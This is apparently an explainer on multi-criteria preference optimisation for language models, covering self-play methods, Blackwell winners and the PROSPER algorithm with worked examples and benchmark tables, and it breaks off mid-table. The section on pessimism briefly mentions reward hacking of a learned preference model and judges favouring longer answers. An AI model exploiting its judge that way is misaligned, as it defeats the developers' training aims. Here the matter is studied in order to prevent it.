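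SPPO ran for three rounds, each on about 20,000 new prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote five responses, and PairRM, a pairwise judge with only 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. The policy then trained on the best and worst of the five. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of GPT-4-Turbo, corrected for length. For Mistral-7B, this win rate rose from 17.1% to 24.8% after the first round, 26.9% after the second and 28.5% after the third. The paper's own version of repeated DPO peaked at 24.2% in the second round and then fell to 22.3%. With Llama-3-8B, SPPO raised the win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%.

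However, the trained SPPO policy was not a von Neumann winner under its own judge, PairRM, since a von Neumann winner would not lose to any other policy. Wu and colleagues also trained a policy with IPO, a relative of DPO that fits the gap between two responses to a fixed target, and its third-round version beat the third-round SPPO policy under PairRM. They attribute this to IPO's longer responses, which PairRM tends to favour. If so, falling short of a von Neumann winner under PairRM may have been an advantage, since SPPO did better with stronger judges.

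SPPO does not penalize drift from the original reference policy. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) added such a penalty to SPPO's loss and raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 28.5% to 35.4% for Mistral-7B and from 38.8% to 43.7% for Llama-3-8B. This fits the earlier finding of Munos and colleagues that some pull towards the reference policy improves on pure self-play, although the two methods apply that pull differently.

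### More opponents, same verdict

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* that using a single opponent makes training oscillate and leaves the policy narrow. Their method, MNPO, extends the game to n players, each of which tries to beat the others on average. If all the players share a judge, they are still interchangeable, so one trained policy is enough. In the main version of MNPO, that policy's opponents are earlier copies of itself.

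These copies don't write any responses. In each round, the current policy writes two responses and the judge chooses between them. Let g(π) stand for log(π(chosen) / π(rejected)). The procedure trains the new policy so that

g(π_new) − [λ₀ g(π_t) + λ₁ g(π_t−1) + …]

approaches a target gap, where the weights λ set the influence of each earlier policy. The opponents therefore serve as reference points for the update. DPO is the special case in which the frozen reference policy is the only opponent, and INPO, a two-player method, uses the current policy and the reference policy. Blending several recent policies makes each step depend less on the quirks of the latest one.

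Wu, Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B for three rounds and compared the results on two sets of open-ended instructions, with GPT-5-mini as the judge:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| MNPO, earlier copies as opponents | 57.3% | 52.3% |

The gain over INPO on AlpacaEval is small but larger than the variation between repeated runs. When the researchers varied the number of players, the AlpacaEval win rate was 53.3% with one player (and so no opponent), 54.3% with two, 57.3% with three and 57.4% with four, so adding the fourth player made almost no difference.

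Adding opponents doesn't add criteria, because the judge still gives one overall verdict per pair, however many earlier policies take part. A response's average win rate against three policies is the same as its win rate against one policy that picks among the three at random, and a von Neumann winner already has a win rate of at least one half against every such mixture.

A second version of MNPO uses several judges, which could stand for different qualities such as helpfulness and safety. Each judge has its own policy, which trains against the other policies. With three reward models as judges, the three policies scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval and between 50.3% and 51.2% on Arena-Hard. But policies with different judges are not interchangeable, so the researchers had to train all three, and they have no proof that the procedure reaches an equilibrium. Because each policy learns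 only from its own judge's choices, a developer who wants one model that satisfies all three judges would still have to decide how to combine those choices.

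## Why does self-play break down when there are several criteria?

A policy judged on several criteria needs a rule for combining its win rates. One rule that avoids weights is to count only the criterion on which the policy does worst, so that, for example, extra detail can't make up for a lack of humour. But under this rule the two players no longer have opposite interests, and self-play stops leading to the best policy.

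### Two answers and two criteria

Let A be the factual mushroom answer and B the funny one. Suppose the judge always prefers A on detail, always prefers B on humour, and declares a tie between identical answers. The learner writes A with probability p and the opponent writes it with probability q. On detail, the learner wins when it writes A and the opponent writes B, and it gets half a win when both write the same answer. Its win rates are

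- detail: 1/2 + (p − q)/2
- humour: 1/2 − (p − q)/2.

Whatever the learner gains on one criterion it loses on the other, so its worst win rate is 1/2 − |p − q|/2.

Suppose the learner has to commit to a policy first. If it always writes A, the opponent can always write B, and the learner never wins on humour. If it writes A 80% of the time, an opponent that always writes B still limits its win rate on humour to 10%. The learner's best choice is to write A half the time (p = 1/2), which guarantees a win rate of at least 1/4 on both criteria. If the opponent commits first, the learner can copy the opponent's probabilities and get a win rate of 1/2 on both.

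With one criterion, the order of moves made no difference because von Neumann's minimax theorem applied. The theorem does not apply here because mixing hurts the opponent. If the learner has p = 1/2, an opponent that always writes A holds it to 1/4 on detail, and one that always writes B holds it to 1/4 on humour. An opponent that writes each half the time lets it score 1/2, because the learner's losses on one criterion cancel its gains on the other. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) attributes a more general minimax theorem to Maurice Sion. That theorem does not cover this case either, because it requires that mixing two options never gives either player a worse result than the average of the two options' results.

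The order stops mattering if the opponent can choose a criterion together with each response. For example, it could toss a coin and challenge the learner with A on detail after heads, and with B on humour after tails. The learner then wins 1/4 of the time on average, whatever its policy and even if it knows about the coin. But the learner chooses only a response, while the opponent also chooses a criterion, so a single policy can't play both parts.

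The definition of the goal must therefore specify which player moves first. The learner is the natural first mover, because developers fix a policy before anyone compares it with the alternatives. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds an order of play to the game with one overall preference. A leader commits to a response, and a follower sees it and tries to improve on it. That method also needs two policies, one for each role.

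### What self-play would learn

The proof by Swamy and colleagues that one policy is enough depends on the two players' win rates adding up to one. This still holds on each criterion, but not for each player's worst win rate across the criteria. For example, if response A always beats response B on one criterion and always loses to it on another, a learner that always writes A and an opponent that always writes B both have a worst win rate of zero.

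In self-play p equals q, so every policy scores 1/2 on both criteria. A policy also scores 1/2 against itself when there is only one criterion, but until training reaches a von Neumann winner, some response beats the current policy more than half the time, and training can move toward that response. When the score is the worse of two criteria, no policy scores more than 1/2 against the current one, and only an exact copy scores 1/2. Self-play would therefore leave the policy where it started, whether that is always writing A, which guarantees a score of only 0, or p = 1/2, which guarantees 1/4.

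Scoring each response separately makes things worse. Suppose the reward for a response is its worst win rate against the current policy, which writes A with probability p and B otherwise. A then gets a reward of p/2 and B gets (1 − p)/2. If p is 0.6, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.2, so training makes A more common, which raises its reward further, until the policy always writes A. The more common response gets a higher reward only because it ties with itself more often. Training therefore moves away from the best policy, p = 1/2, unless it starts there.

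Returning to a weighted sum doesn't help either. If detail has weight w and humour 1 − w, the learner's combined win rate is

1/2 + (2w − 1)(p − q)/2.

When w is above 1/2, the best policy always writes A, and when it is below 1/2, the best policy always writes B. When w is exactly 1/2, all policies are equally good, so no fixed weighting makes p = 1/2 the only best policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning for the worst case, describes the worst score as the lowest weighted average that any choice of weights could produce. Under a worst-case rule, then, the opponent in effect chooses the weights after seeing the policy.

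Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-play methods for a single criterion can't be extended directly to several. At first sight, this seems to leave adversarial training between two policies as the only option.

### Blackwell's target sets

In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, Blackwell (1956) studied games in which the players' choices lead to a list of numbers instead of one number. As Abernethy and colleagues explain, it makes no sense to ask how much a player can secure in such a game, because one list may be better than another in some places and worse in others. Blackwell asked instead whether the player can keep the list inside a chosen set of acceptable results, called a target set. For the mushroom answers, an obvious target set contains every pair of win rates that are both at least 1/2.

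The learner can reach this target by copying the opponent's probabilities if it knows them. A policy fixed in advance can't guarantee the target, because the two win rates always add up to one and are both 1/2 only if p equals q. The minimax theorem rules out such a gap between responding to the opponent and committing in advance when the payoff is a single number, but not when it is a list of numbers.

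Blackwell showed that a weaker version of the theorem holds when the game is repeated. His result applies to any closed target set that is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. If the learner could reach this set whenever it knew the opponent's strategy, then over many rounds it can bring its average result arbitrarily close to the set without knowing the strategy in advance.

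In the mushroom game, the learner can do this by keeping a running total of its wins on each criterion, and writing A if it is behind on detail and B if it is behind on humour. A never does worse than a tie on detail, and B never does worse than a tie on humour, so neither total is ever more than half a win away from an even score. After 100 rounds, both average win rates are within half a percentage point of 1/2, whatever the opponent did.

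A released language model doesn't keep a running score against an opponent, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it. The theorem doesn't cover training either. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes exact best responses, whereas developers train neural networks with approximate ones. The paper describes a comparable guarantee for such training as an open problem.

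### The Blackwell winner

Choosing between responses is usually a single decision and not a repeated game. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, therefore kept the target set but dropped the repetition. Their target set S contains acceptable lists of win rates, one for each criterion. If a list is acceptable, any list that is at least as good on every criterion must be acceptable too. When no policy can stay inside S against every opponent, they choose the policy that strays least from it in the worst case:

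π* = arg min over π of [ max over π′ of distance(P(π ≻ π′), S) ].

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the list of win rates, and π* is called a Blackwell winner. The largest shortfall on any criterion is a convenient measure of distance. In the mushroom example, the target is 1/2 on both criteria and the shortfall is |p − q|/2. The opponent can raise it to p/2 or (1 − p)/2, whichever is larger, so the learner does best with p = 1/2, which limits the shortfall to 1/4. With one criterion and a target of at least 1/2, the learner can always avoid a shortfall, and the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner.

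Bhatia and colleagues prove that target sets can do everything that fixed weights can. For any weights, let the target set contain all lists whose weighted average is at least 1/2. A von Neumann winner for the weighted comparisons is then also a Blackwell winner for this set. The reverse is false, and their counterexample has the same structure as the mushroom game. The only Blackwell winner in the counterexample is the even mixture, but every weighting either picks one response or leaves all policies tied.

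When there are only a few options, standard convex optimisation can find the Blackwell winner from a table of estimated win rates, although the number of comparisons needed for a good estimate grows with the square of the number of options. A language model can write far too many responses for anyone to build such a table.

### A test with self-driving cars

The case for mixtures depends partly on how people judge them. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of a comfortable car and a fast one. Suppose 60% of people prefer the comfortable car overall. If people judged a half-and-half mixture by averaging how each car compares with the comfortable one, the mixture would beat the comfortable car only 45% of the time (half of 50% plus half of 40%). But most people might prefer the mixture to both cars because it is acceptably comfortable and acceptably fast.

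To test this, the researchers built five driving policies for a simulated car. One kept right and drove slowly, one kept left and drove as fast as possible, one was cautious, one steered towards other cars and obstacles, and one kept to the centre lane and overtook when it could. They recorded each policy on an empty road, on a road with cones and in traffic. Fifty people compared all ten pairs of policies on five criteria: which was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash. They also said which car they would rather ride in.

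The cautious policy was the overall favourite, beating each of the others with between 57% and 75% of the votes. It also came first under all nine sets of weights tested, including the average of participants' reported weights. A mixture that beat the cautious policy would therefore beat both the overall von Neumann winner and the top policy under each of those sets of weights.

The researchers had fixed two target sets before collecting the data. The first required a win rate of at least 40% on crash risk, 20% on speed and 30% on the other criteria. Its Blackwell winner, R1, used all five policies, with 30% of the weight on the cautious one and 31% on the overtaking one. The second required at least 25% on every criterion, and also required the win rates for low aggression and low crash risk to add up to at least 90%. Its winner, R2, was mostly the overtaking policy (65%) and the cautious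 one (31%). A further 41 people compared these mixtures with the original policies:

| Opponent | Share preferring R1 | Share preferring R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 66% | 66% |
| Fast | 76% | 73% |
| Cautious | 29% | 66% |
| Obstacle-seeking | 59% | 56% |
| Overtaking | 39% | 51% |

R2 beat the cautious policy by 27 votes to 14, which would be unlikely if people had no preference between them (p = 0.0298). R1 lost to the cautious policy, which 71% preferred. The researchers would have counted a win by either mixture as a success, which weakens the evidence for R2. A simple correction for two attempts doubles the p-value to about 0.06.

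The study suggests that people don't judge mixtures by averaging. Averaging the first group's votes predicts that R2 would win 42% of its comparisons with the cautious policy and R1 would win 40%, but they won 66% and 29%. This is also a problem for the Blackwell winner, because the method assumes that averaging works on each criterion separately. On the question of which car was more conservative, averaging predicts that R2 would win 44% of its comparisons with the cautious policy, but it won 71%. Differences between the two groups may explain part of these gaps.

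It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models. The mixed driving policies picked a new base policy every 18 time steps, so people could see several styles in one drive. With a mixture of language models, someone who asks for a meat substitute gets either the factual answer or the funny one, not a balance of detail and humour, even if the mixture is balanced across many users.

### Is the worst case the right aim?

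A worst-case rule with the same target for every criterion treats trivial and vital criteria alike. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes two answers to a question about the capital of France. One correctly says Paris, while the other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. An equally weighted sum scores the wrong answer higher, as in the seitan example. If these were the only two possible answers, the worst-case rule would do only a little better. The correct answer always wins on accuracy and loses on style, as in the mushroom game, so the Blackwell winner would give the wrong answer half the time.

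This happens only if the policy has no better option. A correct answer with a heading and a friendly closing would at least tie on every criterion, and the Blackwell winner would always give that answer. The objection matters most when criteria conflict, as completeness and brevity often do, or when the policy can't yet write a response that meets them all.

The worst-case rule can also fail to reward improvements on criteria other than the worst. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that a policy with the highest minimum score may still be inferior to another that matches it on the worst criterion and scores higher on others. Breaking ties in minimum score by total score solves this problem.

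Another objection is that preparing for the strongest possible opponent is too pessimistic. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) call Nash learning from human feedback, which uses a single overall preference, "intrinsically more pessimistic" than training on a reward. They doubt that it is always the right objective for a generative model.

Adding criteria makes the problem worse. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and there are ten responses, each the best on a different criterion. On each criterion, the best response beats the other nine, which tie with one another. The best policy writes each response 10% of the time. When it is compared with any one of the responses on the criterion where that response is best, it ties 10% of the time and loses the rest, so its win rate is 5%, counting a tie as half a win. With a single criterion, a von Neumann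 winner is always guaranteed at least 50%. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an opponent who chooses both the criterion and the comparison policy can make all policies look bad, even if some are clearly better than others. Their version of the Blackwell winner limits the opponent by penalising it for moving away from the reference policy.

Target sets offer an answer to the complaint about trivial criteria, because they can demand more on some criteria than on others. In the Paris example, suppose the target is a win rate of c₁ on accuracy and c₂ on style. As long as the result lies between 0 and 1, the Blackwell winner gives the correct answer with probability

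1/2 + c₁ − c₂.

It is right half the time when both targets are 50%. Lowering the style target to 10% raises this to 90%, and removing the style target makes it always right.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, describe a family of target sets that runs from a weighted average to a pure worst case. They work with scores instead of pairwise win rates. A policy with average scores z₁, …, z_K reaches the target if

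(α₁z₁^s + … + α_K z_K^s)^(1/s) ≥ c,

where the weights α add up to one and s is at most 1. With s = 1, the left side is the ordinary weighted average. Lower values of s make low scores count for more. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and style 0.2, and compare a policy that scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.4 on style with one that has these scores the other way round. With s = 1, they get 0.80 and 0.50. With s = −1, they get 0.72 and 0.45, so the rule penalises both for their weak spot but still clearly favours accuracy. As s falls towards minus infinity, both values approach 0.4 and the weights stop mattering. Importance can therefore survive a strong emphasis on weak criteria, but not a pure worst-case rule with one threshold.

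Someone still has to choose the target. Xiong and Singh propose estimating the weights from how often people mention each criterion when they explain their preferences. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether a program could choose a good target set. The choice mattered in their driving study, where one reasonable target produced a mixture that beat the favourite and another produced one that lost heavily. Zhang and colleagues avoid the choice by using the same threshold for every criterion, so PROSPER's objective does not use importance ratings like those RLCF attaches to its checklist items.

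## How does PROSPER reduce a game over a whole rubric to one player?

Finding a Blackwell winner seems to require finding the strongest rival to each version of the policy, and developers would normally have to train a second language model to find that rival. Zhang and colleagues change the game slightly so that a formula gives the strongest rival. Two further steps leave a single policy to train.

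### The three-player objective

The three players are the learner π, a chooser that sets weights w₁, …, w_K on the criteria, and a comparison policy π′. For one prompt, the objective is

max over π of min over w and π′ of [ w₁P₁(π ≻ π′) + … + w_K P_K(π ≻ π′) + β KL(π′, π_ref) ].

Here P_k is the learner's win rate on criterion k, and the weights are at least zero and add up to one. The full objective averages this over prompts, and the chooser can set different weights for each prompt.

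Without the last term, this is the Blackwell winner in another form. The lowest weighted average of the win rates is the lowest win rate, and the shortfall is the threshold minus that number. The comparison policy can always keep the learner's win rates at 50% by copying it, so any threshold of at least 50% only adds a constant, and thresholds of 50% and 90% give the same winner. A lower threshold can leave policies tied. In the mushroom game, where one answer always wins on detail and the other on humour, a threshold of 20% ties every policy that writes the factual answer between 40% and 60% of the time, because each guarantees a win rate of at least 20% on both criteria.

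The last term is new. It penalizes the comparison policy for moving away from the reference policy, and β controls the strength of the penalty. The learner has no such penalty, whereas in Nash learning from human feedback both players do. PROSPER's learner starts as a copy of the reference policy and moves in limited steps, but the objective doesn't keep it close to the reference policy.

V(π) is the lowest value that the chooser and the comparison policy can give the bracket. A Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner is a policy with the highest V. Such a policy exists even if the judge's preferences form cycles, because V gives each policy a single number. Several policies may tie for the highest V. The name makes most sense when the reference policy gives every response the same probability. The KL divergence is then a constant minus the entropy of the comparison policy, so the penalty is smaller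 when that policy spreads its probability more widely.

The learner commits first, and the other two players respond. Both minimize the same value, so their order doesn't matter. The derivation keeps the learner first throughout, so it doesn't need the minimax theorem.

### A formula for the comparison policy

Fix the learner and the weights, and let L(y′) be the learner's weighted win rate against a single response y′. The comparison policy has to find responses with a low L without straying far from the reference policy. DPO starts from the same kind of problem, with a reward to raise instead of a win rate to lower, and the solution has the same form:

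π′(y′) = π_ref(y′) exp(−L(y′)/β) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(−L(y′)/β) over responses from the reference policy, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. To check the formula, call this policy π*. A little algebra turns the bracket in the objective into

β KL(π′, π*) − β log Z.

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π′ equals π*, so the lowest possible value is −β log Z.

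In the mushroom game, suppose the learner writes the factual answer 80% of the time, the reference policy writes each answer half the time, and β is 0.1. On humour, the learner wins 60% of comparisons against the factual answer and 10% against the funny one, counting a tie as half a win. The formula multiplies the reference probabilities by e⁻⁶ and e⁻¹, so the comparison policy writes the funny answer 99.3% of the time. On detail, the win rates are 40% and 90%, so the comparison policy writes the factual answer 99.3% of the time.

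Any average over this policy's responses equals a weighted average over responses from the frozen reference policy, with weights proportional to exp(−L(y′)/β), so PROSPER doesn't need to train a network to represent this policy.

### One criterion for each prompt

The chooser still has to find the weights that minimize −β log Z. For any fixed comparison policy, the bracket is a linear function of the weights. The minimum of several linear functions is concave, meaning it never falls below the straight line between two of its points. A concave function over all possible weightings reaches its minimum at a corner, where one criterion has all the weight. Zhang and colleagues prove the concavity with Hölder's inequality and get the corner minimum from Bauer's maximum principle.

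The chooser therefore only has to compare K numbers, one for each criterion:

V_k(π) = −β log( average of exp(−P_k(π ≻ y′)/β) over y′ from π_ref ).

V(π) is the lowest of these values. In the example, the value is 0.469 for detail and 0.169 for humour, so the chooser picks humour. Equal weights would give 0.5, which is better for the learner than either criterion alone, because the learner's combined win rate would be 50% against both answers and the comparison policy would gain nothing by favouring one. When all the weight is on humour, the comparison policy can concentrate on the funny answer.

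Because the choice is separate for each prompt, rubrics can differ in length and content. Zhang and colleagues trained on WildChecklists, the dataset from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, with a separate checklist for each of its 130,000 instructions.

The other criteria have no influence on an update until one of them becomes the worst. An outside developer trained *Qwen3-8B-PROSPER-baseline* with this rule on four objectives and compared the rule with other ways of combining them. According to the model card, only this rule lost "individual rationality", on truthfulness. In bargaining theory, an agreement loses this property if it leaves some party worse off than no agreement would. Here the loss presumably means that truthfulness fell below its level in the starting model.

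### Updating the learner

V is also concave in the learner's response probabilities, again because the win rate is linear in them when the criterion and the comparison policy are fixed. A method that keeps increasing V by adjusting these probabilities therefore can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. This guarantee doesn't extend to the parameters of the network that produces the probabilities.

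The uphill direction has a simple meaning. For a response z, the gradient is

g(z) = average of P_k*(z ≻ y′) over y′ from the comparison policy,

where k* is the worst criterion. This is just the win rate of z on that criterion against the comparison policy. In the example, the factual answer has a gradient of 0.003 and the funny one 0.503, so the gradient favours the funny answer by 0.5.

Self-play on each response's own worst win rate pushed the policy in the opposite direction. PROSPER avoids this by picking one criterion for the whole policy. It also compares all responses with an opponent that exploits the learner's weakness, rather than with a copy of the learner.

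The update rule is mirror descent, which multiplies the probability of each response by exp(ηg(z)) and rescales. With a step size of η = 1, the probability of the factual answer falls from 80% to 71%, then to 60% and 47%. Detail is now the worst criterion, so the next step raises the probability back to 60%. It then keeps alternating between 47% and 60%, on either side of the best policy at 50%.

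The swings occur because the gradient does not shrink near the best policy, where a different criterion becomes the worst. A smaller step size narrows them. Gao and colleagues note that exact mirror descent on a fixed reward improves the policy at every step, but in PROSPER the criterion and the opponent change with the learner. PROSPER's convergence guarantee therefore covers the best policy of a run, which may not be the last.

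For a language model, Zhang and colleagues approximate this update with REBEL's regression, using the gradient in place of the score. They draw z from the current policy and z′ from the reference policy, and fit the new policy so that

(1/η)(ρ_t(z) − ρ_t(z′)) comes close to g(z) − g(z′),

where ρ_t is again the change in a response's log-probability since the start of the round. Gao and colleagues show that a perfect fit on every pair would reproduce mirror descent exactly. In that case ρ_t/η and g could differ only by a constant for each prompt, so every probability would change by the factor exp(ηg), up to rescaling.

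### The algorithm with a few samples

The formulas contain averages over all possible responses, which PROSPER estimates from samples. In each round, it takes these steps:

1. For each prompt, the current policy writes M responses y₁, …, y_M and the reference policy writes M responses y′₁, …, y′_M. Each policy also writes one extra response, z and z′.
2. The judge compares every y_i with every y′_j on every criterion. The average over i estimates the learner's win rate a_kj on criterion k against the reference response y′_j.
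3. For each criterion, the algorithm averages exp(−a_kj/β) over the M reference responses, takes the logarithm and multiplies by −β. It selects the criterion with the lowest result.
4. It gives each reference response a weight proportional to exp(−a_kj/β) on the selected criterion. The gradient estimate for z is the weighted average of its win rates against these responses, and the same calculation gives the estimate for z′.
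5. The regression fits the new policy to the differences between the two estimates over all prompts.

The win rates are graded preferences rather than counts of wins. Zhang and colleagues rescale the judge's scores from 0–4 to 0–1, so a score of 3 counts as 0.75. In their experiments, they set M to 2 and used four responses per prompt in the regression instead of one pair. They kept only the pairs whose gradient estimates differed most, reasoning that the judge was probably unsure about the others. Their hyperparameter tables don't list β or η.

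With only two samples from each policy (M = 2), the algorithm can easily pick the wrong criterion. In the example, humour is the true weak point. The algorithm picks it 56% of the time, picks detail 11% of the time, and finds the two tied the other 33%. It wrongly picks detail, for instance, when the learner writes one answer of each kind and the reference policy writes two factual ones, because the learner then looks weak on detail. If a coin toss settles the ties, the average push towards the funny answer is 0.225 instead of 0.5. The policy still moves the right way on average, because errors on some prompts only partly cancel the correct choices on others.

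### What β controls

A small β makes it cheap for the comparison policy to leave the reference policy, so the learner faces a nearly unrestricted opponent. A large β holds the comparison policy at the reference policy, so the learner faces a fixed opponent. The mushroom game shows the range:

| β | How often the comparison policy writes the answer that is strong on the chosen criterion | Highest possible V | Factual answers in the best policy if the reference policy writes them 80% of the time |
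|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.250 | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.319 | 63.6% |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.440 | 78.5% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 0.469 | 79.6% |
| Very large | 50% | 0.500 | 80.0% |

The middle columns assume a reference policy that writes each answer half the time. The best learner then does the same, whatever β is, but the value V it can secure rises from 1/4 to 1/2 as β increases. V rises because the opponent gets weaker and because V includes the opponent's penalty. Of the 0.319 at β = 0.1, about 0.25 is the learner's win rate and 0.07 is the penalty. Values of V at different β are therefore not comparable as measures of quality.

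In the last column, the best policy depends on β. Against an unrestricted opponent, it balances the two criteria equally. Against a fixed opponent that writes the factual answer 80% of the time, it copies the opponent's mixture, because any other mixture loses more than half the time on one criterion. A large β thus carries over the reference policy's balance between detail and humour. The effect is this strong only because the learner has just two answers to choose from. If it could write an answer that is both factual and funny, that answer would at least tie on both criteria and be the best choice at any β.

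For large β, a standard approximation shows how the algorithm selects a criterion:

V_k(π) ≈ (average win rate on k) − (variance of the win rate on k) / (2β).

Both terms are computed over the reference policy's responses. At the start of training, the learner is the reference policy, so its average win rate is 1/2 on every criterion. The first choice therefore depends on the variance, and the algorithm picks the criterion on which those responses are most uneven. If nearly all the responses avoid soy and gluten but their jokes range from good to terrible, it starts with humour. If β is so large that the opponent is fixed, the variance term disappears and all criteria tie in the first round, apart from sampling noise.

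### Pessimism about the judge

Zhang and colleagues follow Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, in using the formula for the comparison policy. Gupta and colleagues wanted to prevent reward hacking of a preference model learned from limited data, rather than handle a rubric. In their game, the learner faces both a comparison policy and the least favourable preference model among those that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. The choice of preference model breaks the symmetry between the players, as having several criteria does, so ordinary self-play no longer works.

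Gupta and colleagues also found a reason to restrict the comparison policy. Suppose the data show that response y₁ always beats y₂ but contain no comparisons with y₃. The opponent can then write y₃ and pair it with a preference model in which y₃ wins. Without restrictions, the learner's safest policy is to write y₃ half the time, although nothing is known about it. If the comparison policy can write only responses that the data cover, the learner can safely write y₁ every time. They approximate this restriction with a KL penalty on the comparison policy. PROSPER uses a similar penalty to weaken its opponent, which may also keep the opponent away from strange responses on which the judge is unreliable.

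The formula for the comparison policy has a drawback, because it leaves an average inside a logarithm. As Gupta and colleagues point out, a small batch of responses then no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. PROSPER accepts some bias and computes its estimates from the samples it has. Gupta and colleagues instead replace the strongest comparison policy with a given policy π̄. Since the strongest one produces the lowest value, any other produces an upper bound:

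−β log Z ≤ P(π ≻ π̄) + β KL(π̄, π_ref).

The last term doesn't depend on the learner, so the learner trains only to beat π̄, though the full objective also penalizes it for moving away from the reference policy. The disadvantage is that raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the value beneath it. In the mushroom example, the learner's true value on humour is 0.169, but the bound is 0.35 if π̄ is the reference policy and 0.519 if π̄ is the learner itself. When π̄ is the learner, the bound on detail is also 0.519, so the bound can't be used to tell which criterion is weaker.

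Their algorithm, P3O, uses a moving average of the learner's earlier policies as π̄. There are too many possible preference models to check one by one, so P3O trains one to lower the learner's win rate and penalizes it for departing from the model that best fits the data. P3O doesn't train a comparison policy, but it is still a form of two-player adversarial training because it trains the preference model against the learner.

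Gupta and colleagues tested P3O on summarisation and on a helpful assistant task, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the evaluator. P3O's summaries beat DPO's 65% of the time and those from Nash-EMA, a version of Nash learning from human feedback, 66% of the time. On the assistant task, Nash-EMA won 67% of its comparisons with P3O, but its responses were roughly 40% to 50% longer and more than half of them were lists. P3O did much better against Nash-EMA when the evaluation criteria included conciseness as well as helpfulness.

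The simplest choice for π̄ is the reference policy itself, which amounts to a very large β in PROSPER. Zhang and colleagues also trained this version, called PROSPER-VB (for "variational bound"), to test whether the adaptive opponent is worth using.

### Limits of the reference policy and the list

PROSPER's comparison policy can only reweight responses that the reference policy already writes, whereas a trained opponent can learn to write responses that the reference policy hardly ever produces. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the reweighting can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 but only 2.7 at β = 1.

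With few samples, the practical limit is much tighter. Suppose the reference policy writes the funny answer only 1% of the time and β is 0.1. Under the exact formula, the comparison policy chosen to beat the learner on humour would write it 60% of the time. But two samples from the reference policy include the funny answer only about 2% of the time. In the other 98% of cases, both samples are factual, so a learner that always writes the factual answer ties with them on both criteria and the comparison doesn't show that it lacks humour. More samples would help but would require more judge comparisons.

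The reference policy also stays frozen while the learner improves. If the learner eventually beats nearly every reference response on every criterion, reweighting those responses can't produce a strong opponent, and the remaining differences between criteria become hard to see.

The other restriction is that someone has to be able to list the criteria. Concavity reduces the choice of weights to K comparisons, but it gives no such short list when the opponent chooses from a continuous range of judges. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the opponent picks both a comparison policy and a complete table of pairwise preferences within a fixed distance of the estimated table. The formula for the comparison policy still applies, and what remains is concave in the table. But the set of allowed tables has a curved boundary instead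 of a few corners, and the worst table could lie anywhere on it. Minimising a concave function over a general convex set is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known that works in every case.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore solve a substitute game with four players: the learner, the comparison policy, the table of preferences and a variable that sets the penalty for departing from the estimated table. All four change during training. The value of the substitute game never exceeds that of the original, apart from a small approximation at the edges of the table, so a policy that does well in the substitute is also robust in the original. When nobody can list the criteria, RLAC's trained critic is the alternative.

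## What did the experiments with PROSPER show?

Zhang and colleagues tested PROSPER on prompts, each with a written checklist. It improved both models they trained, and on most measures it beat a weighted sum of the checklist scores. It is less clear whether the worst-case rule caused these results, because PROSPER differs from the weighted sum in several ways and the published results don't include scores on the worst criterion.

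### The training runs

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on WildChecklists, whose prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots. They used Qwen3-14B as the judge because its verdicts agreed relatively well with their own judgments. It scored each pair of responses ten times per criterion, five times in each order.

Each run had two epochs, and each epoch used fresh responses from the current policy. Two epochs is a small number for a method meant to follow the policy's changing weaknesses. The learner starts as a copy of the reference policy, so the choice of criterion can reflect the effects of training only in the second epoch.

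PROSPER used four responses per prompt in the regression, which make six pairs. The researchers pooled the pairs from all prompts and kept those with the largest gaps, apparently the top 15% in the first epoch and the top 17% in the second. That leaves about one pair per prompt on average.

The main baseline was RLCF, the weighted-average method. The researchers rebuilt it with PROSPER's update rule, so that rule can't explain the difference in results. But RLCF's judge scores one response at a time and PROSPER's compares two, so the difference could come from the judging as well as from how the methods combine criteria.

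### Scores on open-ended prompts

GPT-5-mini judged the answers on both AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. The plain scores are uncorrected win rates against a fixed opponent. AlpacaEval's length-controlled score corrects for answer length, and Arena-Hard's style-controlled score corrects for both length and formatting.

| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
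|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.32 |
| 7B, RLCF (rebuilt) | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.24 |
| 7B, RLCF (original checkpoint) | 42.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 | 28.08 |
| 7B, PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.61 |
| 3B, before training | 20.6 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 12.79 |
| 3B, RLCF (rebuilt) | 22.8 | 22.9 | 26.2 | 11.62 |
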